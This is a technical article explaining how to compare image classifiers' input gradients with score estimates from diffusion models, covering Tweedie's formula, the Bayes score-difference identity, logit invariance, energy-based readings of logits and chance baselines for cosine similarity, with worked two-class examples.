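# Using diffusion-model scores as reference directions for classifier input gradients

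## Background: classifier gradients, scores and denoisers

An image classifier takes an image and returns a class. The image is represented as a list of numbers, x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network turns x into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Both steps are differentiable, so we can calculate how fast an output changes as each number in x changes. The input gradient is the list of these rates, or the derivative of a classifier output with respect to x. It has as many entries as x, so researchers can display it as an image. It is also the direction in pixel space in which a small step raises the output fastest.

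The direction of a classifier's input gradient may or may not be related to how real images vary. One way to find out is to compare it with the score, a direction that depends only on the distribution of the images. Diffusion models, a family of image generators, provide estimates of the score.

### What the input gradient measures

The input gradient is simplest for a linear classifier with a single logit f(x) = w·x, where it equals the weight vector w for every image. With three pixels and w = (2, −1, 0), raising the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the logit, raising the second by 0.1 subtracts 0.1, and changing the third has no effect. Each entry of a deep network's gradient also gives the logit's sensitivity to one pixel, but the gradient differs from image to image and is accurate only for small changes to that image.

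A gradient can correctly describe an accurate classifier and still look like nothing a person would recognise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy example of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label is +1 or −1. Suppose one feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by 0.04 towards the label. A linear classifier that ignores the reliable feature and averages the weak ones is right more than 99% of the time, because the noise averages out. Its gradient is 1/10,000 on every weak feature and zero on the only feature that is informative by itself.

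If an adversary can move every feature by up to 0.08, which is small next to the noise, the average lands on the wrong side and accuracy drops below 1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack. Its gradient has a single non-zero entry, so the two classifiers have entirely different gradients even though they solve the same task.

Real networks behave much like the averaging classifier. An adversarial example is an image with a small added perturbation δ, usually imperceptible to people, that makes a network choose the wrong class. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary training loss L with its worst case over all perturbations up to a size ε:

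min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights and y the correct label. In practice, the training program moves each image a few steps along the gradient of the loss, bringing it back within ε of the original whenever it goes further, and then updates the weights on the result. This helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. A standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images had 0% accuracy under attack (its robust accuracy), while a highly robust one reached about 71%.

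### Gradients that people recognise

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people find relevant. When the team allowed perturbations much larger than those used in training, following an adversarially trained network's gradient often produced an image that could pass for another class. The same procedure on a standard network only made the image grainy. The researchers called these experiments "only exploratory".

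It was possible that all this was a quirk of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested the idea on networks made robust by a different route, randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier outputs the average of a base network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

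The averaging guarantees that the predicted class stays constant within a certain distance of x. In the main experiments, the base network was trained with random noise but not with adversarial examples. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network (a ResNet-50) with σ = 0.5 and performed gradient ascent on a target class's logit, estimating the gradient at each step from 20 noisy copies. The resulting images resembled the target class. The perturbations were large, with length 40 for pixels scaled to the range 0 to 1. For a standard ImageNet input, that is about a tenth of the range at every pixel value if spread evenly. With σ = 1.0 the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered fragments of the object over the image.

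So adversarial training is not necessary for the effect. Kaur and colleagues left its cause open, but the name they gave it is still used. They called it perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that people see as meaningful changes to the pictured object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found the term used both for gradients that are large at relevant features of a given image and for the ability to generate images by following gradients over many steps. They also observe that gradients averaged over noisy inputs look sharper. A model may have one of these properties without the others. Comparing a gradient with a score at a single image gives the most direct evidence about the gradient at that image, and only indirect evidence about what following gradients for many steps would produce.

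Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, later found that the link also runs in the other direction, since training a classifier to have aligned gradients makes it more robust. Researchers still use adversarially trained networks for their aligned gradients, for example to construct explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026). However, when Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and climbed the gradient until the network was 90% confident, they got recognisable pictures only from the most robust networks, and only for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable pictures.

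### The trouble with judging by eye

Nearly all of the early evidence consists of pictures judged by eye. Some choices about how to make the pictures were also based on appearance. Kaur and colleagues, for instance, maximized the averaged logit instead of minimizing the smoothed network's loss because the results looked better. Visual judgment is reasonable for a demonstration, but it works poorly for ranking two classifiers whose gradients both look roughly right.

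*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on robustness, also argues that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualizations and need a rigorous definition of alignment. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the slow progress in explaining the phenomenon to purely qualitative descriptions of it. Good accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's gradients are meaningful either. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy.

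The field lacked a reference direction that comes from the data rather than from the classifier under test. The score is a natural candidate, and Srinivas and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to compare the gradients of robust classifiers quantitatively with an independent estimate of the score. That estimate comes from another trained network and has its own errors, but those errors do not come from the classifier under test.

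### Density, score and data manifold

A probability density p(x) is high where images are common and low where they are rare. The score, ∇ log p(x), is the gradient of the log-density and points in the direction in which log p(x) increases fastest. Models of a density usually give it only up to an unknown constant factor, p(x) = q(x)/Z, and computing Z is intractable for images. The score can be computed without Z, because log Z does not depend on x and so has zero gradient.

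Natural images fill almost none of pixel space. Researchers usually assume that they lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface of far lower dimension than pixel space. For the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 10 by one method and a lower bound of about 20 by another, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. At any point on the manifold, a vector can be split into a tangent part, along the surface, and a normal part, perpendicular to it. Slightly turning a dog's head in a picture changes the image roughly along tangent directions. The change from adding random noise is almost entirely normal, because if the manifold has dimension 20, a random direction has on average only 20/3,072 of its squared length, well under 1%, in the tangent directions.

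The density is zero off the manifold, so its logarithm is undefined there. The score of the raw data may therefore be undefined or unstable, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every image, with a standard deviation σ called the noise level. The noise spreads the data over the whole space, so the blurred density p(x; σ) is positive everywhere and its score always exists. Each noise level has its own score. From here on, "score" means the score of the blurred data unless stated otherwise.

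### Why a denoiser gives the score

A diffusion model learns these scores without computing a density. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) describes the training procedure in the form that later comparisons with classifiers use. The network is a denoiser, D(x, σ), whose input x = y + n is a clean training image y plus noise n of level σ. Training penalises the squared difference between the network's output and y.

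It cannot recover y exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy x. The output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, each weighted by how probable it is given x. Call this average E[y | x]. The link to the score then takes three lines. The blurred density is a sum of bell curves N(x; y, σ²), one centred on each possible clean image:

p(x; σ) = ∫ p(y) N(x; y, σ²) dy

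The gradient of a single bell curve with respect to x is the curve itself times (y − x)/σ². Differentiate under the integral and divide by p(x; σ), since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p over p:

∇ log p(x; σ) = ∫ [ p(y) N(x; y, σ²) / p(x; σ) ] · (y − x)/σ² dy

The term in square brackets is, by Bayes' theorem, the probability density of the clean image y given the noisy x. The integral is therefore an average over clean images:

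∇ log p(x; σ) = (E[y | x] − x)/σ² = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ²

The last step assumes a perfect denoiser, so for a trained network the right-hand side is an estimate. The score is the correction that the denoiser makes to the noisy image, divided by the variance of the noise. *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images* (2025) credits this formula to Miyasawa (1961), and textbooks often call it Tweedie's formula.

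A one-dimensional example shows how the denoiser gives the score. Suppose each "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and take σ = 0.5 and a noisy value x = 0.3. At x, the bell curve around +1 has relative height exp(−0.7²/0.5) = 0.375, and the one around −1 has exp(−1.3²/0.5) = 0.034. The clean value was therefore +1 with probability 0.917 and −1 with probability 0.083, so the ideal denoiser returns 0.917 − 0.083 = 0.834. The score is (0.834 − 0.3)/0.25, or about 2.13, and points towards +1. Moving x from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the logarithm of the blurred density by 0.0214, a slope of 2.14, which agrees with the score.

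With σ = 2, the two bell curves overlap so heavily that the probabilities at the same point are 0.54 and 0.46. The denoiser returns 0.075, and the score is −0.056, which points the other way, towards the mean of the data. For real images too, the ideal denoiser's output approaches the average of the whole dataset as the noise grows. The meaning of σ also depends on the pixel scale. Karras and colleagues represent pixels from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the 0 to 1 used in the smoothing experiments, so the σ of 0.5 in Kaur and colleagues' work corresponds to 1.0 in the diffusion model's units.

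The score described so far is the unconditional score, which is the score of all images together. The conditional score is the score of the images in one class, and a denoiser that receives the class label as an extra input estimates it by the same formula. Karras and colleagues trained denoisers of both kinds on CIFAR-10. In the example with σ = 0.5, let +1 be one class and −1 the other. Given the class +1, the denoiser always returns +1, so the conditional score at 0.3 is (1 − 0.3)/0.25 = 2.8, while the unconditional score is 2.13. The difference, 0.67, is the rate at which the log-probability of the class +1 rises with x. By Bayes' theorem, the conditional score is the sum of the unconditional score and this rate, and Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) use this decomposition to combine a classifier with a score model in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-Based Data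 Generation*.

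## Which classifier gradient corresponds to which score

A researcher comparing a classifier with a diffusion model can differentiate a logit, a probability or the loss, for one class or summed over all of them. The diffusion model supplies one conditional score per class and one unconditional score. Even a perfect classifier can look unrelated to the data if the researcher compares its gradient with the wrong score.

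### Bayes' theorem and the score difference

For a class y and an image x, Bayes' theorem reads

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

where p(x | y) is the density of images in the class, p(y) is the share of the class in the data, and p(x) is the density of all images. Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x. The share p(y) does not depend on x, so it drops out:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

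The right-hand side is the conditional score minus the unconditional score, or the score difference for short. The identity holds at every noise level (Sadat, Kansy and colleagues, 2024, *No Training, No Problem*), as long as all three terms refer to the same noisy image. The left-hand side is then the gradient of the log of the noisy-input posterior, the true probability of the class given an image to which noise of level σ has been added. Ganz and colleagues use the identity to estimate the correct input gradients for a classifier. Ordinary classifiers receive clean images, so Ganz and colleagues have to assume that log p(y | x) is about the same for the clean image and the noisy one.

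The unconditional score is itself a mixture of the conditional scores. The density of all images is the sum of p(j) p(x | j) over the classes j. The gradient of a density is the density times the gradient of its logarithm, so differentiating the sum and dividing by p(x) gives

∇ log p(x) = Σⱼ [ p(j) p(x | j) / p(x) ] ∇ log p(x | j) = Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The unconditional score is the average of the conditional scores, each weighted by the probability of its class at x. If an image belongs to class y with probability 99%, the difference between y's score and the unconditional score is therefore only a hundredth of the gap between y's score and the probability-weighted average score of the other classes.

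Srinivas and colleagues use this weighted form to show which parts of the conditional scores cancel in the difference. If an image's background is statistically independent of the label, it contributes the same vector to every conditional score. Because the weights sum to one, subtracting the weighted mean removes that vector completely, leaving only the contribution of features that help distinguish the classes.

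A Bayes optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the input, so the gradient of its log-probability equals the score difference and, in general, neither score alone. The gradient of the probability p(y | x) points in the same direction, since it is the gradient of log p(y | x) multiplied by a positive number. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), points in the opposite direction.

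Strictly, this works only for blurred data. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a Bayes optimal classifier for clean images has no defined output off the data manifold, so its gradient in directions normal to the manifold could be anything. With blurred data, the identity fixes the gradient in all directions.

### A worked example with two classes

Suppose each image has two pixels and belongs to one of two equally likely classes, A and B. After blurring, each class is a Gaussian cloud with variance 1, centred on (1, 0) for A and on (−1, 0) for B. The second pixel has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Consider the image x = (0.5, 1).

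The score of a Gaussian cloud is its centre minus x, divided by the variance. For class A this gives (0.5, −1), and for class B it gives (−1.5, −1). The squared distances from x to the two centres are 1.25 and 3.25, so A is e¹ times as probable as B, and p(A | x) = 0.731. The unconditional score is the weighted mean:

0.731 · (0.5, −1) + 0.269 · (−1.5, −1) ≈ (−0.038, −1)

The score difference for class A is therefore about (0.538, 0). Differentiating log p(A | x) gives the same result without using scores. In this example p(A | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)), where x₁ is the first pixel. The derivative of log p(A | x) with respect to x₁ is 2(1 − 0.731) = 0.538, and the derivative with respect to the second pixel is zero.

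The cosine similarity of two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The perfect classifier's log-probability gradient has a cosine similarity of 1 with the score difference, 0.45 with the conditional score and −0.04 with the unconditional score. This classifier would therefore seem mediocre if the conditional score were the reference, and unrelated to the data if the unconditional score were used instead.

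With 100 uninformative pixels instead of one, each at a distance of 1 from its mean, the cosine between the classifier gradient and the conditional score would fall to 0.05, although the classifier would still be perfect.

The weights in the unconditional score are easy to get wrong. Sadat and colleagues estimate this score by giving a conditional denoiser a random label that is independent of the noisy image. They argue that such a label has a constant probability, so its gradient is zero and only the unconditional score remains. But a denoiser trained on real labels should still return the score of whichever class it is given. In the example, that score is (0.5, −1) or (−1.5, −1), depending on the label. Weighting these equally gives (−0.5, −1), but the unconditional score is (−0.038, −1).

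The two answers agree at very high noise, where the noisy image carries almost no information about the class. Sadat and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network need not match the unconditional score exactly, but they report no practical problem, since the generated images were almost identical to those from the standard method. This is good evidence that the shortcut works for generating images, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is a safe reference for the gradient at a single image.

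### Why accuracy does not fix the logit gradients

Researchers often differentiate the logits instead of the probabilities. Write fⱼ(x) for the logit of class j. The softmax function computes

p(y | x) = exp f_y(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp g(x), which cancels. The probabilities for every image stay the same, as do the accuracy and the loss, but every logit gradient changes by ∇g(x), which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

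In the two-class example, three classifiers that give the same probabilities for every possible image have logit gradients that align very differently with the conditional score of A. The logits f_A = x₁ and f_B = −x₁ make a perfect classifier. At x = (0.5, 1), the gradient of f_A is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the score. Adding −2x₂ to both logits changes the gradient to (1, −2), with a cosine of 1. Adding 10x₂ instead changes it to (1, 10), with a cosine of −0.85.

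In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier, by adding the same quantity to every logit. This quantity was ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of an output with respect to a late layer to mark the relevant part of an image. When they used logit gradients, the altered network's heatmaps highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The heatmaps did not change when they used gradients of the probabilities instead.

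These are a few illustrations rather than a systematic test, and they involve a late layer instead of the pixels, but the algebra is the same. Lerma and Lucas also show that the derivative of the loss with respect to the added quantity is zero, so further training on the same loss would not remove that quantity.

The log-probability gradient is immune to such shifts. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax gives

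∇ log p(y | x) = ∇f_y(x) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇fⱼ(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the gradient of a class's log-probability. That gradient is the class's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted sum of all the logit gradients, and both terms change by ∇g(x) because the probabilities sum to one. The shift also cancels when one logit gradient is subtracted from another. For a Bayes optimal classifier, ∇f_A − ∇f_B equals the conditional score of A minus that of B. In the example, this difference is (2, 0).

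The identity applies to a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right throughout a neighbourhood of x. If the probabilities are only close to right, the log-probability gradient may be very different from the correct one. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency term, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, this term changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change the slope by up to 1, which is nearly twice the length of the correct gradient in the example.

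### Logits as log-densities

Since the predictions leave g(x) open, one can use it to store something else. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use it for the density of the images. They define a joint density of images and labels,

p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

where Z is an unknown constant. The energy of an image with its label is −f_y(x), so common combinations have low energy, and models of this form are called energy-based models. Summing over the labels gives a density for images alone, p(x) = Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x) / Z. Dividing the joint density by this one gives back the ordinary softmax, so the classifier itself has not changed.

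The gradients follow directly. Neither Z nor the class shares depend on x, so

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇f_y(x)

∇ log p(x) = ∇ log Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇fⱼ(x)

Under this reading, the gradient of a class's logit is that class's conditional score, and the softmax-weighted sum of all the logit gradients is the unconditional score. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gradient of the class's log-probability, in agreement with Bayes' theorem.

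These are the scores of the density that the logits imply, which may be very different from the density of real images. For example, the logits f_A = x₁ and f_B = −x₁ give a perfect classifier, but the implied density grows without limit as x₁ increases, so Z is infinite and there is no proper density. Subtracting (x₁² + x₂²)/2 from both logits recovers the true density. The gradient of f_A at x = (0.5, 1) then becomes (0.5, −1), which is exactly the conditional score. Subtracting the same function from both logits does not change the predictions, so they cannot be used to identify the correct shift.

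### Why a plain sum over classes does not work

Under the energy-based reading, the unconditional score corresponds to the sum of the logit gradients over all classes, with each gradient weighted by p(j | x). Srinivas and colleagues omitted these weights when they compared the sum with an unconditional score on CIFAR-10, so the energy-based reading does not support their comparison.

Adding up the logits gives, up to a constant, the logarithm of the product of the class densities, which is high only where all the classes overlap. The density of all images is a sum instead, so it is high wherever any one class is common. In the example, with logits that equal the true log-densities, the gradients sum to (−1, −2). This is the score of a single narrow cloud centred on (0, 0), between the two real clouds. The cosine between this summed gradient and the unconditional score is 0.91.

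The error is mild here because the two classes have fairly similar probabilities at this image. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is clearly a horse, the horse gradient dominates the weighted sum unless another gradient is very large, while the plain sum weights all classes equally. The two sums are guaranteed to point in the same direction only where all the classes are equally probable or have the same conditional score.

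The plain sum of the logits also has a problem unrelated to densities. It equals the mean logit times the number of classes, and the predicted probabilities don't determine that mean, because they depend only on how far each logit lies above or below it. For example, if the two logits are x₁ and −x₁, their sum is zero everywhere, so its gradient has no direction to compare. Summing the probabilities instead doesn't help, since their sum is always one and its gradient is always zero.

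### Do trained logits behave like log-densities?

Training could still push the logits towards the log-density of the data, even though accuracy doesn't require it. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested this might explain why the gradients of ordinary networks have visible structure. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using a network with 78.01% accuracy. They added score matching, a training term that fits the gradient of a model's log-density without needing Z, to bring the implied density closer to that of the data. They also trained one network with a term that had the reverse effect and another with a penalty on the length of the logit gradient.

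The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher implied density than real ones, so its logits were poor log-densities. The team then generated images by gradient ascent on one logit. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.47% of the images from the ordinary network, 72.75% from the network trained with score matching, and 16.40% from the one trained with the reverse term.

This pattern fits the hypothesis, and the visual quality of the gradients followed the same pattern. However, the simple penalty on gradient length did best, with 80.07%. Score matching also penalises long gradients, so smoothness may account for much of its benefit. Srinivas and Fleuret left this question open.

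Results for adversarial training are similarly mixed. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tracked the energies of adversarial examples over 50 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Each update lowered the joint energy of an image and its label, but its effect on the energy of the image alone fluctuated around zero. One would expect this, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the image's energy but not the loss.

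Zhu and colleagues also found that following the gradient of a single logit produced better pictures of ships than the log-probability gradient did. The evidence is a few rows of pictures, but the result makes sense if the logits of a robust classifier carry some information about the density, because generating images of a class requires the conditional score. In the two-class example, following the conditional score leads to the centre of class A at (1, 0), while following the score difference increases x₁ without limit and never corrects the second pixel.

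Grathwohl and colleagues train the network directly to make the reading true, by adding log p(x) to the training objective. At each step they draw images from the model by following the gradient with added noise, then lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of the drawn ones. Their network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for an ordinary classifier. Its Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 38.4, against about 25 for dedicated generators of the time. *EGC* (2023) combines the same idea with diffusion training, so that one network classifies images in its forward pass and generates them from the gradient of its density summed over labels. Almost all tests of such joint models have used images, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026).

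Recent work has used energies mainly to study robustness. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on ordinary classifiers change the implied density of the image as well as the class probabilities, and that different attacks change it differently. During successful adversarial training, attacked images kept roughly the same energy as the originals. When a fast version of the training suddenly failed on test images, the gap between their energies rose sharply.

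*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a mean energy gap of 10.18 between clean and attacked images, which corresponds to a factor of about 26,000 in the implied density, and its accuracy under attack was 0.06%. The joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues had a gap of 5.93 and an accuracy of 7.28%, while an adversarially trained network had a gap of 1.46 and an accuracy of 55.08%. However, the energies of generated and real images overlapped much more for joint models than for adversarially trained networks.

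Adversarial training and density training shape the logits differently, and a robust classifier is not necessarily a good density model. But both 2025 studies compare energy values, and two images can have the same energy even when the gradient at each points in a wrong direction. Testing the direction requires comparing the gradient with an independent score.

The training objective can change which score a logit gradient should match. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang et al., 2026) extended joint models to 256 × 256 ImageNet images. It replaced the unstable density term with the simpler task of telling real images from artificial ones made by gradient steps. As a result, the model learns where real images lie but not how common each one is.

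Yin and colleagues show that the ideal logits under this objective are f_y(x) = log p(y | x) wherever real images occur, and that the energy of the image alone is constant there. For those images, the softmax-weighted sum of the logit gradients is therefore zero, and the gradient of a single logit equals the score difference. In an ideal model of the kind that Grathwohl and colleagues train, the gradient of a single logit would equal the conditional score. Ganz and colleagues train logit gradients to match the score difference, which suits logits that are log-probabilities but not log-densities.

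### Table of pairings

In the table, every score refers to data blurred at the same noise level σ, and each assumption must hold in a neighbourhood of the image.

| Classifier quantity | Matching score | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of log p(y \| x), or of p(y \| x); the loss gradient with its sign reversed | Score difference for class y | The classifier's probabilities equal the noisy-input posterior |
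| Gradient of one logit minus the gradient of another | Conditional score of one class minus that of the other | The classifier's probabilities equal the noisy-input posterior |
| Gradient of a single logit, read as a log-density | Conditional score of its class | exp f_y(x) is proportional to the true joint density of image and label; accuracy does not ensure this |
| Gradient of a single logit, read as a log-probability | Score difference for its class | The probabilities are correct and Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x) is constant, as in the ideal model of Yin and colleagues (there only along the data) |
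| Softmax-weighted sum of all logit gradients | Unconditional score | Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x) is proportional to the true density of all images |
| Plain sum of all logit gradients | None in general | Gives the direction of the unconditional score if the logits are true log-densities and all classes are equally probable at x |

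## What a cosine similarity between the two directions means

The cosine similarity between a classifier gradient g and the matching score s, g·s / (‖g‖ ‖s‖), measures how well their directions agree. A small step of length ε along g raises the log-density by about ε g·s/‖g‖. A step of the same length along s raises it by about ε‖s‖, the most that any step of that length can achieve. The cosine is the first rise divided by the second, so at a cosine of 0.3, a step along the classifier's gradient gives 30% of the largest possible rise. The squared cosine, 0.09, is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the score, and the other 91% is perpendicular to it.

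Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of both vectors, so it conveniently gives the same value for the gradients of p(y | x) and log p(y | x). But it also hides saturation. A classifier that is almost certain of its answer can have a log-probability gradient close to zero, and in an average over images, the direction of that gradient counts as much as that of a much longer one.

The cosine is signed, so differentiating the loss instead of the log-probability flips its sign. It doesn't depend on where pixels are in the image. Shuffling the pixels of both vectors in the same way leaves it unchanged, even though neither vector would then look like anything recognizable. Large entries still dominate. In a gradient with 3,072 entries, one entry of 50 among entries of ±1 makes up 45% of the squared length.

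### The chance level

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of them points along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other, which is a unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates sum to one and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d. The first coordinate is also as likely to be negative as positive, so the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d.

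For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072 and the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.018. This falls to 0.009 for 64 × 64 images and 0.0026 for 224 × 224 images. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares text embeddings, uses three standard deviations as its significance threshold because about 99.7% of random pairs fall within it. The same rule gives a threshold of 0.054 for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32.

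Averaging over images lowers the threshold for statistical significance further. The mean of 1,000 independent cosines between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.0006, so a mean cosine of 0.01 would be about 17 standard deviations from zero. Yet a small step along a gradient with that cosine would raise the log-density only 1% as much as a step of the same length along the score. With enough images, almost any alignment is statistically significant, so the size of the cosine matters more than its significance.

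### Why images need a wider baseline

The calculation above assumes that all directions in pixel space are equally likely. That holds for white noise, but neighbouring pixels in smooth images are correlated, so two such images can differ in fewer independent ways.

Suppose g and s are unrelated random vectors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix. Rotate the axes so that the components are uncorrelated, and call their variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Each product gᵢsᵢ then has mean zero and variance λᵢ², so the dot product has variance Σλᵢ². If no single component dominates, the squared length of each vector is close to Σλᵢ. Dividing gives

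Var(cos) ≈ Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1/d_eff, where d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective dimension d_eff equals d when all components have equal variance and 1 when one component has all of it. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, derived the variance of the cosine similarity to compare the effects of drugs on cells. Climate scientists had long used the same effective dimension for weather maps. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, found that it helps make standard tests of the correlation between two maps approximately valid.

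Salvatore and colleagues used the same measure to estimate that the images of a CIFAR-10 class have about 10 dimensions. If gradients and scores varied as those images do, the cosines of unrelated pairs would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, and a cosine of 0.5 would not be unusual.

That is probably too pessimistic, because gradients and scores are not photographs. A milder case is a random 32 × 32 colour image with mean zero, the same pattern in all three channels, and power that falls as 1/k² with spatial frequency k, the typical rate for natural images. Its effective dimension is about 70, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.12, between six and seven times the white-noise value.

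The gradient and the score can have different covariances. If their components are uncorrelated along the same axes, with variances λᵢ for the gradient and μᵢ for the score, the variance of the cosine is Σλᵢμᵢ / (Σλᵢ Σμᵢ). For a gradient that resembles white noise, this is 1/d however smooth the score is. The chance distribution of the cosine gets wider only when both vectors concentrate their variance in the same components. A standard network with noisy gradients and a robust one with smooth gradients can therefore have different chance levels against the same reference, so each network needs its own baseline.

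A wider baseline still has mean zero, so averaging over many images removes the scatter. Averaging does not help if the vectors share a fixed pattern. Smith and colleagues show that two independent vectors from the same distribution then have an expected cosine of about the pattern's share of their mean squared length. If a general darkening of the image accounts for a fifth of that squared length, the cosine between unrelated vectors will average about 0.2.

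All of this can be estimated from a sample of gradients and scores, but small samples give effective dimensions that are too low. In an example from Bretherton and colleagues, 100 independent observations of a field with an effective dimension of 20 give an average estimate of 16.7. When there are only as many observations as effective dimensions, the estimate is about half the true value. Underestimating the effective dimension makes the baseline too wide, which at least errs on the side of caution.

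The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a finding. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) compared word vectors with random Gaussian points that had the same mean and covariance. Both gave nearly the same value for a statistic that earlier researchers had used, when low, as a sign of tree-like geometry. Their local dimensions did differ, at 26 to 27 for the word vectors and 61 to 71 for the random points. Quigley regards a difference from points with no preferred direction as weak evidence by itself.

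The same method should work for gradients. A researcher can draw random fields with the same mean and covariance as the scores, compute their cosine similarities with the classifier's gradients, and check whether the real scores have higher similarities.

### A random baseline for robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues used a random baseline in their study of CIFAR-10 networks, but they compared two subspaces rather than a gradient and a score. For each class, they found the k directions that account for 90% of the variance of natural images. They also generated images for that class by gradient ascent from random noise, and found the m directions along which those images vary most. Their alignment score is the average cosine of the principal angles, which are found by pairing the closest directions of the two subspaces, one pair at a time.

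For a random m-dimensional subspace with m at least k, the squared cosines average m/3,072, so the score expected by chance is above zero. At m = 3,072 the subspace is all of pixel space, and the score is 1 for any network.

When m equaled k, the standard networks scored about the same as random subspaces, and the most robust networks scored only slightly better. As m increased, the scores rose almost linearly and stayed close to the random baseline, so without that baseline the rise might have been mistaken for alignment.

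These numbers suggest that robust networks haven't learned the structure of images, but they only measure the results of long gradient ascents from random noise. At a real photograph, a robust network's gradient could still have a reasonably high cosine similarity with the score.

### The ceiling set by the reference

The reference r comes from a trained diffusion model, so it only approximates the true direction t, though we have treated it as exact so far. The cosine between r and t is ρ. A perfect classifier's gradient points along t, so its measured cosine with r is also ρ. If ρ is 0.6, a measured cosine of 0.6 could come from a perfect classifier.

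For an imperfect classifier, let all the vectors have length 1 and split each into a part along t and a part perpendicular to it:

r = ρ t + √(1 − ρ²) e

g = a t + √(1 − a²) f

Here e and f are the directions of the two errors, and a is the cosine we want to know. The measured cosine is

cos(g, r) = aρ + √(1 − a²) √(1 − ρ²) (e·f)

If the errors are unrelated, e·f is close to zero and the measured value is aρ. For example, if the measured value is 0.4 and ρ = 0.8, the classifier's true alignment is 0.5.

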